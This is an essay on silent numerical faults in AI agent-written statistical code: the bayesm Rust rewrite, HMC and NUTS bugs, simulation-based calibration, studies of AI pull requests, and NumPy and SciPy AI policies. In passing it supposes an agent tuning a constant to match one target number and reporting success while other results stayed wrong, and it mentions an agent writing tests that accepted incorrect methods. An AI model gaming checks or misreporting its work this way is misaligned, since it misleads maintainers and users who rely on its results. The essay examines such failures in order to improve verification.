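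Many bayesm models are hierarchical, meaning they estimate each respondent's own coefficients (for price, brand and so on) as well as the average and spread of those coefficients across the population.

### What the base rewrite had to match

GPT-5.2 wrote the Rust version with little guidance beyond the word "continue", and Bai and Ho spent less than five hours steering it. They compared each population mean with the original package's:

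gap = |rewrite's mean − original's mean| ÷ original's posterior standard deviation

Any gap above 0.25 counted as a failure. The main test used data from 332 people who each made 16 choices among five cameras. The rewrite passed every run and was 2.3 to 9.5 times as fast as the original. It also reproduced the results of a published pricing study that used bayesm.

On a single processor thread, the largest gap was 0.177 with 100,000 draws and 0.237 with 200,000. Random error should usually shrink with more draws, so the increase is odd. It may be chance, but Bai and Ho do not explain it. The 0.237 gap is also close to the limit.

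The limit itself, 0.25 posterior standard deviations, is sensible. If two correct programs each produce 400 effective draws, the difference between their means has a standard error of √(2/400), or 0.07 posterior standard deviations, so chance alone would rarely push the difference past the limit. A shift of 0.25 also has little effect on intervals, since a nominal 95 per cent interval would still cover 94 per cent.

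But the criterion compares only posterior means, so it ignores the width of the posterior. Suppose the original gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and a faulty rewrite gives 2 and 0.2. The means match, but the rewrite's 95 per cent interval is 1.6 to 2.4 instead of 1.2 to 2.8, and it covers only about 67 per cent of the true posterior. Comparing means also can't detect errors in how parameters vary together, or in any parameter left out of the comparison.

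### A scale turned upside down

One of the extensions added Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampler that the original bayesm lacks. HMC treats the current parameter values as the position of an object on a surface whose lowest points are the most plausible values. It gives the object a random push, follows its path for several small steps, and then accepts or rejects the place where it ends up. In each step, the position changes as follows:

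new position = old position + ε × (momentum ÷ mass)

All the parameters share the step size ε, but each can have its own mass m. According to *MCMC Sampling*, a chapter of the manual for the widely used statistical modelling language Stan, the random momentum has a variance equal to m. Its typical size is therefore √m, and the typical move is ε × √m ÷ m, or ε/√m.

A good sampler takes longer steps along parameters with wider posteriors, so the typical move should be proportional to the posterior standard deviation σ. That requires 1/√m = σ, so the inverse mass 1/m should equal the posterior variance σ².

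The agent's function returned 1/σ² instead, so the typical move became ε/σ, or ε/σ² standard deviations. A parameter with nine times the standard deviation of another therefore moves 9² = 81 times less relative to its own standard deviation. The table uses standard deviations of 1 and 9, with ε set so that the narrower parameter moves by half its standard deviation.

| Inverse mass (narrow, wide) | Narrow parameter's move | Wide parameter's move | Wide move as a share of its width |
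|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior variance, which is correct (1, 81) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1/2 |
| The same for both (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/18 |
| One over the variance, the fault (1, 1/81) | 0.5 | 0.056 | 1/162 |

Raising ε doesn't help, because all parameters share the same step size, and the simulated path becomes unstable once the steps exceed about twice the width of the narrowest parameter.

This mistake is easy to make because the same rule can be written in two ways. Stan's manual sets the mass matrix, the table of all the masses, to the inverse of the estimated covariance, while *Using Variational Inference to Improve the Efficiency of MCMC Algorithms* (2026) sets the inverse mass matrix to the covariance itself. A programmer who remembers that the rule involves an inversion, and is writing a function named `inv_mass`, can invert once too often.

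The fault showed up in a model of count data. Its widest parameter, log_alpha, was about nine times as wide as the others and barely moved during the whole run. (Bai and Ho don't specify the measure of width. The handicap was a factor of 81 if they meant standard deviation, or 9 if they meant variance.) The narrow coefficients overshot, jumping from one side of the posterior to the other at each draw. Because alternating high and low draws cancel out in the average, some of these coefficients had an effective sample size about 3.6 times the number of draws, which would have made the sampler look excellent to anyone who checked only those coefficients.

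Bai and Ho confirmed the cause in two ways. They plotted the learned scales against the posterior variances, and every point fell on the line for one over the variance. When they also made the sampler ignore the learned scales and use the same mass for every parameter, the lowest effective sample size in runs of 4,000 draws rose from 24 to 368.

### Why the first tests passed

Bai and Ho had first tried the new samplers on simulated choice data, using models with four and eight coefficients that had roughly equal standard deviations. If every standard deviation is 0.2, the correct scale is 0.04 but the faulty function returns 25, so the typical move is 5ε instead of 0.2ε. However, the program tunes ε automatically during warm-up and settles on a value 25 times smaller, which makes every move the right size again.

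With the fault active, HMC produced effective draws 1.83 times as fast as the older sampler on the eight-coefficient model. NUTS, a variant that chooses the length of each path automatically, produced them 1.45 times as fast. Both passed the comparison of means. After all the corrections, the ratios were 1.60 for HMC and 1.72 for NUTS, so the fault had barely shown up in this test.

Specialists in these algorithms have made related mistakes. Hoffman (2013), in *diagonal adaptation failing*, told Stan's other developers that a new version was performing badly on a simple regression. Over 16 runs of 1,000 draws, the lowest effective sample size ranged from 0 to 227, compared with 153 to 307 for an older version. He pointed out that multiplying every mass by the same number is equivalent to rescaling the step size. The new code changed the overall scale of the masses at the end of the warm-up,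 which left no time to readjust the step size. The code had passed every unit test before the merge, but the project had no unit tests for the samplers.

### Slow convergence and bias

With the wrong masses, HMC is inefficient but still converges to the correct distribution. The proof in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2012) works for any positive masses. It requires that the random momentum match the masses in use and that the simulated paths be reversible and preserve volume. The final accept-or-reject step then corrects for numerical error in the path. An inverted mass matrix breaks none of these conditions, so the error in HMC's estimates still shrinks as the run gets longer.

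An unfinished run can still pass a comparison of means. If the effective sample size of 24 is accurate, the estimated mean would have a standard error of 1/√24, or about 0.2 posterior standard deviations, and the run would pass the 0.25 criterion for that parameter roughly three times in four. Convergence diagnostics are much better at detecting this fault than a comparison of means.

The second fault made the sampler settle on the wrong distribution, which convergence diagnostics such as R-hat do not catch. When this happens, all the chains agree with one another, R-hat is close to 1, and longer runs only make the wrong answer more precise.

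NUTS builds a path from the current position, repeatedly doubling its length forwards or backwards at random until the path begins to turn back on itself. It then picks a point on the path as the next draw. The probability of picking each point has to follow exact rules, or the draws will favour some values too much. Bai and Ho report a defect in how the agent's code constructed the path, but they don't say which step was wrong. On the choice models, this version of NUTS had an R-hat of 1.002 or better, and its means were within 0.1 standard deviations of the older sampler's. The error biased a covariance parameter, which describes how preferences vary across the population, and comparing the means had not revealed it.

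Stan itself once had a similar fault. Its developers rewrote part of NUTS for version 2.10, and releases up to 2.13 slightly underestimated posterior variances. The problem was found when a user reported it. In the forum thread *Stan 2.10 through 2.13 have broken samplers*, a developer explained that they had missed the bias in testing because it "affects only variances but not means". According to the release note for version 2.14.0 (Stan, 2016), the fix was made on 26 December 2016.

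### Simulation-based calibration

Bai and Ho found the NUTS bias with a test from Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. It needs no reference implementation and no known posterior, which makes it a partial answer to the test oracle problem. It works as follows:

1. Draw a "true" parameter value at random from the prior.
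2. Simulate a dataset using that value.
3. Run the sampler on the simulated data.
4. Count how many of the sampler's draws fall below the true value. This count is the true value's rank.
5. Repeat hundreds of times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the sampler is correct, every rank is equally likely, because given the simulated data, the true value and the sampler's draws all come from the same posterior. With 9 draws, the true value should have each rank from 0 to 9 in about a tenth of the repetitions.

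The repetitions matter because a single recovery test can make faulty code look better than correct code. Talts and colleagues use a model in which the prior and the measurement error are both normal with variance 1. If the true value is 0 and the measurement is 2.1, the correct posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the true value is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. Code that wrongly sets both variances to 10 gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.24, which puts the true value only half a standard deviation away.

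The shape of the histogram is a clue to the fault. It is U-shaped when posteriors are too narrow, because true values land at the extremes too often, and has a hump in the middle when they are too wide. A tilt means the draws are systematically too high or too low. Bai and Ho saw a tilt for the covariance parameter.

This test can also be more sensitive than their comparison of means. Suppose a sampler's draws are always too high by 0.25 posterior standard deviations, which is just small enough to pass the comparison. In 1,000 repetitions, about 151 true values would fall in the lowest tenth of the ranks and 63 in the highest. A correct sampler would average 100 in each, and chance alone typically moves those counts by only 9 or 10.

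After correcting the NUTS code, Bai and Ho ran 500 to 1,000 repetitions for each model, and the ranks were consistent with a flat histogram. However, they pooled each sampler's parameters in the final plots, so opposite tilts in two parameters could cancel out.

A larger weakness of calibration is that a sampler that ignored the data and returned draws from the prior would pass, because the true values also come from the prior. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) shows that ranking a quantity that depends on both the data and the parameters, such as the probability of the data given the parameters, removes this weakness. Bai and Ho's comparison with the older sampler would probably have exposed such an extreme failure anyway.

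A sampler can also pass simulation-based calibration (SBC) on average but fail on a researcher's own dataset. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a version of SBC that checks the sampler conditional on the observed data.

The main drawback of this test is computing time. At about a minute per fit, as in the shorter camera run on one thread, 1,000 repetitions would take about 17 hours. The original package would take about 40 hours, so a faster rewrite also shortens the test. The repetitions are independent, so a computing cluster can run them in parallel.

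### A correlation of 0.991

The other extension was a rewrite of bayesm.HART, an existing package that relates respondents' characteristics to their preferences using decision trees instead of bayesm's straight-line relationship. Trees can reveal a group of customers that behaves quite differently from the rest.

Bai and Ho compared the two versions on data from 946 people choosing between credit cards. Both programs estimated 14 coefficients for each person, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.991. Yet the rewrite's averages for 11 of the 14 coefficients were more than 0.25 standard deviations from the original's. Its average for Out_State was 1.20 too low. According to RDocumentation's *Bank Card Conjoint Data*, the data came from a regional bank that wanted to offer cards outside its usual area, so this coefficient probably mattered most to the bank.

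Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. An invented example with three people and three coefficients shows how much two correlated sets can differ.

| Coefficient | Original predictions | Rewrite's predictions | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fee | 3, 4, 5 | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Brand | −1, 0, 1 | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | +0.5 |
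| High interest rate | −5, −4, −3 | −5.5, −4.5, −3.5 | −0.5 |

Across all nine pairs, the correlation is 0.990, almost the same as in the real case. But if the relevant standard deviation is 0.5, every coefficient is off by a full standard deviation, which is four times the limit. The correlation is still high because people like low fees and dislike high interest rates, and any roughly correct program will reproduce that large difference. Within each row the correlation is exactly 1, as it would be if the rewrite had multiplied every prediction by 0.7.

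The real discrepancy came from shrinkage, which pulls estimated effects towards zero so that the model does not fit noise. The original package adjusts the pull to each coefficient's scale, using covariances it estimates as it runs. The agents replaced that rule with one fixed constant. If typical effects are around 2 for one coefficient and 0.2 for another, a pull strong enough to keep noise out of the small effects will also flatten the large ones.

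Bai and Ho varied the constant and measured how much of the variation in the Out_State coefficient the model explained. The share was 21.4 per cent in the original. In the rewrite it was 6.3 per cent with a tighter constant, 15.2 with the agents' choice and 27.2 with a looser one, so a constant between the last two would presumably have matched the original. An agent told to match only that number could have found such a constant and reported success while other coefficients were still wrong. None of the settings that Bai and Ho tried brought all 14 coefficients within the limit.

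Calibration might or might not have caught this fault. Talts and colleagues show that the histogram becomes U-shaped if the sampler's prior is much narrower than the one that generated the data. But if an agent uses the same fixed constant in both the sampler and the simulator it writes, the two will agree and the histogram will be flat.

The corrected version again scales the shrinkage to each coefficient. Changing the old constant no longer affects the result, which proves that the constant is no longer used. Bai and Ho do not report how many of the 14 coefficients now fall within the limit, which would be more direct evidence that the correction worked. They also fixed a routine that had rebuilt a large matrix at every step, and the extension went from 3.6 times slower than the original to 2.6 times faster.

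### Choosing an acceptance criterion

Li and colleagues suggest that the base rewrite went better because each of its functions had a direct counterpart in the original package. This probably explains part of the difference, but the HART extension also had an original version. Bai and Ho found the fault by comparing the two versions' coefficients one at a time, and would have missed it if they had checked only the correlation.

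The criterion should cover the quantities that users report. Researchers who use bayesm publish intervals as well as means, so a test could also compare posterior standard deviations. With 400 effective draws from each program, the ratio of two standard deviations has a standard error of about 5 per cent, so a limit of 15 per cent would rarely reject a correct program. That limit would easily catch an interval half the correct width, but detecting smaller errors takes longer runs. According to the Stan forum thread, the bias it describes would be noticeable only with thousands of effective draws.

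The choice of test problems matters as much as the limit. Testing on one simulated model with a wide parameter and a narrow one would have revealed the inverted masses on the first day. The error would have gone undetected in tests on any number of models whose parameters all have the same width.

Bai and Ho describe calibration runs for the corrected samplers but none for the base rewrite. The base rewrite was the part of the project that seemed to work the first time, but there is less evidence that its intervals are correct than that its means are.

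## AI contributions in repositories and the checks people apply

Bai and Ho knew which code their agents had written, and they had an original package to compare it with. Maintainers of a public project often have neither advantage when a stranger sends them a change. They may also have many changes to read. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) says GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026.

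Researchers have measured the complexity, style, security and later history of some AI-written changes, and have collected faults that developers blamed on AI. They do not seem to have measured how often such changes make a program return wrong numbers.

### Pull requests that nobody discussed

*The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) examines AI agents' pull requests that maintainers merged or rejected without comment. The sample came from AIDev, a public dataset of more than 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents. Of the 7,191 pull requests to Python projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), 5,015 had no comments, and 4,762 of those were no longer open.

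OpenAI's Codex accounts for 4,557 of the 4,762 pull requests, so the study is mostly about Codex. Maintainers merged 96 per cent of Codex's pull requests, but only 54 per cent of the 205 from the other four agents.

A maintainer can read a change and merge it without comment, so the lack of comments doesn't prove that nobody checked the code. Some of these pull requests may also have come from the projects' own developers, who gave the agent its task and looked at the result before the merge. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* points out that if a developer reviews a change while talking to the agent, the pull request contains no record of that review.

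Hasan and colleagues ran three automatic checks on each project before and after the change. The first measured complexity, which depends on the number of branches and loops. Complexity rose after 37 per cent of the changes and fell after 3 per cent. The second looked for poor coding practice and found more problems after 31 per cent of the changes and fewer after 10 per cent. The most common problems were overlong lines and duplicated code. The third looked for security weaknesses and found the same number before and after 98.5 per cent of the changes.

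None of these checks tests whether a program's results are right. The two-pass variance formula needs two loops when written out explicitly, and the one-pass formula needs one, so the complexity check would score the faulty one-pass version as an improvement.

Hasan and colleagues conclude that these measures do not explain which pull requests maintainers accepted. That seems too strong for Codex, where complexity rose in 54 per cent of rejected changes but only 36 per cent of merged ones. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance with 192 rejections. Perhaps maintainers were warier of big changes, which tend to add more branches.

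### Comments that credit an AI model

In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for AI-written code in ordinary files by searching GitHub for comments, such as "by ChatGPT", that credited one of 11 AI tools. They found 19,816 files through the end of 2025 and worked out which function or file each comment referred to. Hand checks confirmed 87 of 100 sampled functions and 98 of 100 sampled files.

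The comparison code matched the AI-written code in project, language and approximate length, but dated from before the project's first known use of AI. The two groups had nearly the same structure. CodeQL, a program that searches code for known patterns of error, raised 10.0 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code and 13.6 per 1,000 lines of the older code. About half the alerts in each group concerned code that had no effect, such as an unused variable. CodeQL would probably not flag the one-pass variance formula, which is valid code and uses all its variables.

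The AI-written code needed more work later. There was little difference in the first week, but over 30 and 90 days developers returned to it more often and were slightly more likely to make a commit labelled with a word such as "fix" or "revert". Mao and colleagues infer that AI shifts some effort from writing code to maintaining it.

Hidden faults that surfaced over time would produce this pattern, but the choice of comparison code might also produce it. Mao and colleagues took the older code only from periods when the project's size was fairly stable, and they don't describe the same restriction for the AI-written code. Developers revise code more often when a project is growing, regardless of who wrote the code.

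### Faults that developers blamed on AI

In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) searched public commits from January 2022 to October 2025 for messages in which developers blamed an AI tool for the problem they were fixing, such as "fixing issues due to Claude". Of 914 candidates, 230 were genuine. The researchers also read 299 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub and interviewed 20 people who program with AI. They sorted the issues they found into 87 types.

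Mistakes in what the code does made up the largest share of the total, at 38.8 per cent. They included 71 uses of an unsuitable algorithm, 44 unhandled special cases and 32 function calls with the wrong settings. There were only 8 arithmetic errors.

Some of these faults would give no warning. In one project, Copilot's code sorted poll options alphabetically "for no reason", according to the developer who removed it. Another developer blamed both Copilot and "my poor review skills" for a call to a similarly named but wrong function. Nineteen of the 20 interviewees mentioned subtle bugs that are hard to spot by reading the code.

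The count of only 8 arithmetic errors is not very reassuring, because most software does little arithmetic. The commit sample also includes a fault only if a developer noticed it, knew that an AI tool wrote the code and said so in the commit message. A numerical fault in a library could easily meet none of these conditions.

Unsuitable algorithms came up 54 times in the conversations but only 7 times in the commits. Tufano and colleagues think this is because developers rarely commit code whose logic is visibly wrong. That is probably true, but algorithms with less visible errors would also be missing from the commits, because nobody has fixed them yet.

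### What the samples leave out

| Study | Evidence that AI wrote the code | What the study misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | AIDev lists an agent as the author of the pull request | Code that a person took from an agent and submitted herself |
| Mao and colleagues | A comment beside the code credits an AI tool | AI-written code without such a comment |
| Tufano and colleagues | A developer blamed AI in a commit message, conversation or interview | Faults that nobody noticed, or that developers fixed without mentioning AI |

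None of the three studies gives separate figures for scientific libraries. Suppose a contributor has an agent rewrite NumPy's variance function, checks the result and discloses the agent's help in the pull request. She has followed NumPy's rules, but her change probably wouldn't appear in any of the studies' samples, because she opened the pull request herself, the code contains no comment about AI, and nobody has yet traced a fault to the change.

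*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) identifies AI-written code by the labels that some coding assistants attach to their commits. These labels are trustworthy but cover only part of what the assistants write. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, built a detector that classifies code from the code itself and applied it to the top 1,000 GitHub repositories. A detector can find undisclosed AI use, but it also makes mistakes. For example, if 100 of 1,000 changes are AI-written, and a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 900, then 45 of the 135 changes it flags are human work.

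Pull requests may become a less complete record of code changes. The company behind the code editor Zed turned them off for one of its products, where developers review and merge changes inside their conversations with agents. By mid-September 2026, 33 people had made 570 changes there, and none of those changes would appear in a study of pull requests.

### No documented case so far

Nobody seems to have published a case of an AI-written change in a released scientific library altering users' results, although a thorough search of projects' bug reports might find one. The closest examples are the errors described in OpenAI's field report, which the developers of the affected projects found themselves.

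Tufano and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that internal Amazon documents described AI-assisted changes as a partial cause of a series of serious outages. But unlike a wrong regression coefficient, an outage is obvious within minutes, and engineers then look for the change that caused it.

The lack of reports would be stronger evidence if silent errors were usually found quickly. The historical faults took about 6 to 15 years to find, and agents have been writing library code in quantity for perhaps two years. If 20 AI-written faults entered scientific libraries a year ago, and each has the same chance of discovery every year, with an average wait of ten years, there is about a 14 per cent chance that none has been found yet.

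Someone also has to connect the fault with AI. A maintainer who corrects a formula will describe the mistake in the release notes, but has little reason to look up who or what wrote the line. If only one discovery in ten mentions AI, the chance of having no report that mentions it after a year rises to 83 per cent, even with all 20 faults in circulation. These numbers are invented, but numbers less favourable to the argument would lead to a similar conclusion.

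The scarcity of documented cases is evidence against frequent, gross errors. If AI-written changes had often broken the mean or the standard deviation on ordinary data, thousands of people would have noticed within days. It is very weak evidence against rare faults that appear only with unusual data. There are few well-documented cases of human mistakes in scientific libraries either, though human programmers have had decades to make them.

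### How researchers check AI-written code

A contributor or user who checks AI-written code carefully could catch a fault before it does harm. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, asked researchers who program to describe one recent task they had used AI for and how they decided whether the result was acceptable. They collected 527 accounts in July and August 2025 and could classify 506. Nearly all the respondents were in the United States, 40 per cent were student research assistants, and 62 per cent mainly used ChatGPT.

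The last column of the table below shows each check applied to the one-pass variance formula, which returns 29.33 instead of 30 for four values near 10^8. Respondents could mention more than one check.

| Check | Share of accounts | Would it reveal the wrong variance? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% | No, it runs normally |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% | Probably not, since 29.33 is a plausible value |
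| Reading the code | 19.4% | Only to a reader who knows about cancellation |
| Looking at a graph | 16.2% | Probably not |
| Domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% | Probably not |
| Consulting documentation or published work | 8.9% | Probably not, since many textbooks give the same formula |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% | Yes, if the data had a large mean |
| Automated tests | 2.8% | Yes, with the same kind of data |
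| Asking another person | 2.0% | Only if that person knows about cancellation |
| Checking the mathematics by hand | 1.2% | Yes, with the same kind of data |

The figures for the rarer checks are probably too low. Respondents wrote down what came to mind, and O'Brien and colleagues counted "I tested it" as running the code unless they clearly meant automated tests. In the same survey, 28.7 per cent said they regularly used unit tests, which check individual functions. Even so, the gap between 28.7 and 2.8 per cent suggests that many people who know how to write tests didn't write any for the code they got from AI.

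Researchers were more careful with mathematics. Of the 59 who had used AI for mathematical or scientific computing, 34 described more than one check and only 7 relied on running the code alone. Some compared the output with textbook examples or an earlier version of their program. But 31 of the 88 who were debugging only ran the code, which shows that an error message has gone but not that the fix is right. One respondent admitted to reading the code less as it became more complicated, and "just running the code and seeing what happens".

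Experience made little difference to which checks people used. People's confidence in their own judgement rose with their confidence in the AI tool and in their ability to do the task alone, but it was not clearly related to which checks they described or how many. A contributor's assurance that she has checked a change is therefore weak evidence unless she also says how she checked it.

Most of these people were writing code for their own research, and contributors to NumPy may well be more careful. But an error in a library would eventually show up in these researchers' own code. If they judge that code by whether it runs and the output looks reasonable, they are unlikely to notice that a library function has started returning 29.33.

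*Scientific Software in the Age of Vibe Coding* (2026), listed among Oak Ridge National Laboratory's research, draws on surveys and focus groups of scientific programmers. "Vibe coding" means describing a program to an AI model and largely accepting what it writes. The article argues that wider use of AI will strain the existing arrangements for keeping scientific software rigorous and valid. The survey gives this prediction some support, since few respondents mentioned tests or a second reader.

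### What the projects require

SciPy's developers based their AI policy largely on SymPy's, and NumPy's developers then based theirs on SciPy's. NumPy's *AI Policy* requires contributors to understand both their change and the existing code around it. They must name the AI tools they used, say how they used them, and identify the AI-written parts. The project rejects any pull request without this disclosure. Contributors may not use AI to speak for them in discussions, except to translate or correct grammar.

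scikit-learn's *Contributing* guide likewise requires disclosure and bans fully automated pull requests, and maintainers close submissions that appear to break these rules without reviewing them. It also asks contributors to test AI-written code, not just understand it. Other requirements apply to everyone's code. Two core developers must approve each change, and a bug fix must come with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.

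| Rule | Main purpose | Effect on silent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and explain the code | Correctness, and saving reviewers' time | Helps if the contributor also understands how the code behaves on difficult data |
| Disclose the use of AI | Helping reviewers, and tracing copyright problems | Helps if reviewers then look more closely |
| No pull requests from autonomous agents | Making a person responsible | Adds one reader |
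| No AI-written comments or descriptions | Good communication | Makes it easier to tell whether the contributor understands the change |
| Respect copyright | Avoiding legal trouble | None directly |
| Add a test that fails before the fix (scikit-learn) | Correctness | Shows that the fix works for the tested case |
| Approval by two core developers (scikit-learn) | Correctness | Adds a reader who knows the project |

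The rule about bug fixes is the most specific of these, but SWE-bench applies much the same standard, and about a fifth of the accepted patches in the largest study were wrong. For changes that affect speed, scikit-learn asks for a benchmark and a profile showing where the program spends its time. A contributor who submitted the one-pass variance formula would have to show that it was faster. The guide doesn't also require a comparison of old and new results on difficult data, so only the project's tests and reviewers could catch an error.

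Smaller projects have similar rules. Palaeoverse's *AI policy* requires contributors to declare that they have reviewed all AI-written code and that it passes the tests on their own computer. The developers of FiPy, a library from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, say they adopted their policy because of the effort reviewing takes.

The *Proposal for SciPy to adopt the same AI policy as SymPy* also gave workload as its first reason, saying that AI-written pull requests were increasing and that maintainers needed a written policy to point to. It recommended SymPy's text partly to avoid a long argument.

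These projects are fairly typical in allowing AI at all. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined the AI policies of popular open-source projects and found that 83.3 per cent permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9 per cent forbid it. Just under half require disclosure.

### The argument among NumPy's developers

NumPy had no formal position on AI when David Cournapeau asked the project's mailing list about one in February 2026 (*Current policy on AI-generated code in NumPy*). He was writing a replacement for ARPACK, an old Fortran package that finds eigenvalues of large matrices. He thought AI could help him finish quickly, but feared that using it might keep his work out of SciPy.

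A developer named Nathan replied that he was nervous about "subtle inconsistencies and hallucinations", especially in code that people had accepted from AI with little thought. He wanted AI-written code to be reviewed much more carefully than human code because it contains different kinds of error. Sebastian (2026) agreed. He expected both the contributor and the maintainer to understand every change, so that at least two people had seen it, and he thought NumPy could lose its users' trust if that number suddenly fell. He said many contributors find it hard to foresee how a change will affect existing users, so this falls more to the maintainer.

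Ralf Gommers, who wrote NumPy's policy on backwards compatibility, argued that a project should not tell people which tools to use, and that each contributor is responsible for using them well. He also expected AI to benefit the code. It could check that every function follows the project's design rules, such as the rules for which number type results when a program combines two different types. It could also explain parts of NumPy that have almost no documentation, and give contributors feedback that maintainers have no time to write.

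Matthew Brett, another participant, objected that a project should also think about who will maintain it in five or ten years. If contributors learn less because AI does the work, a policy may reasonably take that into account. Gommers thought it presumptuous to decide for other people how they learn, and said that the available studies were inconsistent and already out of date. Brett's concern also applies to correctness over the long term, because future maintainers will need to recognise errors such as a bad variance formula, and people mostly acquire that skill by working on such code.

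Nathan and Gommers disagree less than they seem to, because Nathan was worried about code that contributors submit without much thought, while Gommers was describing what careful people can do with the same tools. An agent might introduce an inconsistency in one function and find three old ones elsewhere. Neither offered numbers, and evidence on whether AI makes different mistakes from people is limited. Eight of the 20 people Tufano and colleagues interviewed said many AI faults resemble human ones, but nearly all of them also described faults specific to AI.

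Gommers did recommend one restriction. He advised Cournapeau not to let AI write substantial parts of the algorithm, because so few programs do this job that the model might reproduce copyrighted code. He saw no such problem with unit tests, error handling and other routine code. Although his concern was legal, following his advice would also keep AI out of the part of the library where a silent error is most likely. But AI could still write the tests, and Ferguson's agent wrote plausible tests that accepted incorrect methods.

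In a reply to Gommers on the same mailing list, Stéfan (2026) wrote that a rule about understanding one's own patch had felt unnecessary before AI, because people could hardly have written the patch otherwise. He considered disclosure useful but not strictly necessary. Gommers had already quoted four principles (transparency, responsibility, understanding and respect for copyright) from Scientific Python's January 2026 blog post *Community considerations around AI*. The post warns that AI can introduce subtle bugs because it lacks knowledge of the wider system, and that maintainers will have to fix them. It also expresses hope that AI will take over routine chores and leave maintainers more time to design algorithms.

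### Time to review

An agent can write a change in minutes, but a maintainer still has to read it. A few months after SciPy adopted its AI policy, a maintainer, Jake, wrote that many new contributors were still giving a bug report to an agent and immediately submitting whatever it produced. He said discussing such a pull request is pointless because the reviewer is just prompting the model indirectly. A contributor in *A policy on generative AI assisted contributions* had made the same complaint earlier. In *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*, Jake suggested requiring first-time contributors to write their own code.

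Other developers had doubts about his proposal. One feared losing some of SciPy's most valuable contributors, people who fix a single problem that affects their own software and never come back. Another thought effort mattered more than experience or the use of AI. A third pointed out that such rules work only on people who read them, who weren't the ones causing the problem.

Low-quality pull requests rarely cause silent errors directly, because maintainers reject most of them, but they do use up review time. A maintainer with ten hours a week and 20 worthwhile changes to review can give each one 30 minutes. If 20 poor ones also arrive and she treats them all equally, each gets 15 minutes. If she can dismiss the poor ones in 5 minutes each, the worthwhile ones get 25. A rule that lets her close a pull request quickly might do more for correctness than its wording suggests, provided she spends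 the time she saves on the difficult changes.

Extra review time helps only if the reviewer knows what to look for, and the total hours available don't show how many come from specialists in numerical analysis.

### Whether the rules reduce errors

None of these projects has shown that its rules reduce the number of wrong results. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* offers its data to anyone who wants to study what such policies achieve. Simply comparing errors before and after a policy would be misleading, because projects tend to adopt one when AI-written changes are increasing, so errors could rise afterwards even if the policy helped. Silent errors also take so long to find that the count for 2026 will be incomplete for years.

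Disclosure works only if contributors are honest. In the NumPy discussion, Nathan expected people to use AI without saying so. If reviewers look harder at disclosed changes, or reject more of them, a contributor in a hurry has a reason not to disclose. Reviewers would then check undisclosed changes less closely, even though those changes may need more scrutiny.

Disclosure could still be useful after a release. If maintainers found that a model tended to drop checks for "not a number", they could search for every change made with it and examine those first. NumPy and SciPy ask contributors to name the tool, which makes this possible within each project. Searching across many projects would be harder, because projects ask for different details and have no common format.

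## Methods that find errors ordinary tests miss

Several kinds of test can expose errors that appear only on unusual data, without anyone working out the right answer for each input in advance. Rules about disclosing AI use and understanding the code don't help a reviewer see these errors. The tests take more expert time than ordinary ones, and each misses certain kinds of error.

### Rules that hold for every input

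An ordinary test pairs an input with its expected output. In property-based testing, a developer instead writes a rule, such as "a variance is never negative", and describes the valid inputs. A program then generates many inputs and searches for one that breaks the rule.

The search can miss a fault if the developer describes the inputs badly. If the program picks each value independently from a wide range, the spread will usually be about as large as the mean, and the one-pass variance formula will appear correct. Generating a large mean and small deviations separately would quickly expose the fault, but a developer who thinks to do this already partly suspects it.

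Many developers also find it hard to think of suitable rules. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave this job to a coding agent built on Claude Code and running Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025. The agent read a module's code and documentation, proposed rules supported by what it read, and tested those rules. When a test failed, the agent decided whether the code or the test was wrong, and wrote a report if it concluded that the code was. It produced 984 reports across 100 Python packages, including NumPy, SciPy and pandas.

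Two of the researchers judged 50 of these reports, drawn at random from the highest-scoring four-fifths. They found that 56 per cent described real bugs and 32 per cent described bugs worth reporting to the maintainers. With so small a sample, the true share of real bugs could be anywhere from 42 to 70 per cent. The two judges also often disagreed before discussing the cases. The model's scores for its own reports helped considerably to identify valid ones, as 18 of the 21 reports with top marks were valid. Maaz and colleagues don't say how many of the valid reports concerned wrong numbers, and one of their examples is a missing bracket in a colour code.

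Maaz and colleagues put the computing cost at $9.93 per valid bug, assuming that the excluded fifth of reports was as good as the rest. If that fifth contained no valid reports, the cost would be about $12. Human review costs far more. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a later phase in which three hired experts checked the most serious candidates, spending an average of one hour on each. The researchers then checked each one again themselves. At the earlier validity rate of 56 per cent, an hour per report comes to about 1.8 hours of review for every real bug.

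A rule can also be wrong for the code it tests. The agent assumed that Easter always falls on a Sunday, and found that the date package python-dateutil sometimes returned another day for the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the date belongs to a different calendar.

### Random numbers below zero

The most relevant bug the agent found was in numpy.random.wald, which draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. According to NumPy's documentation, this distribution is used to model reliability, stock returns and interest rates. Every value from it is positive, but when the agent tested this property, it found settings for which NumPy returned negative numbers.

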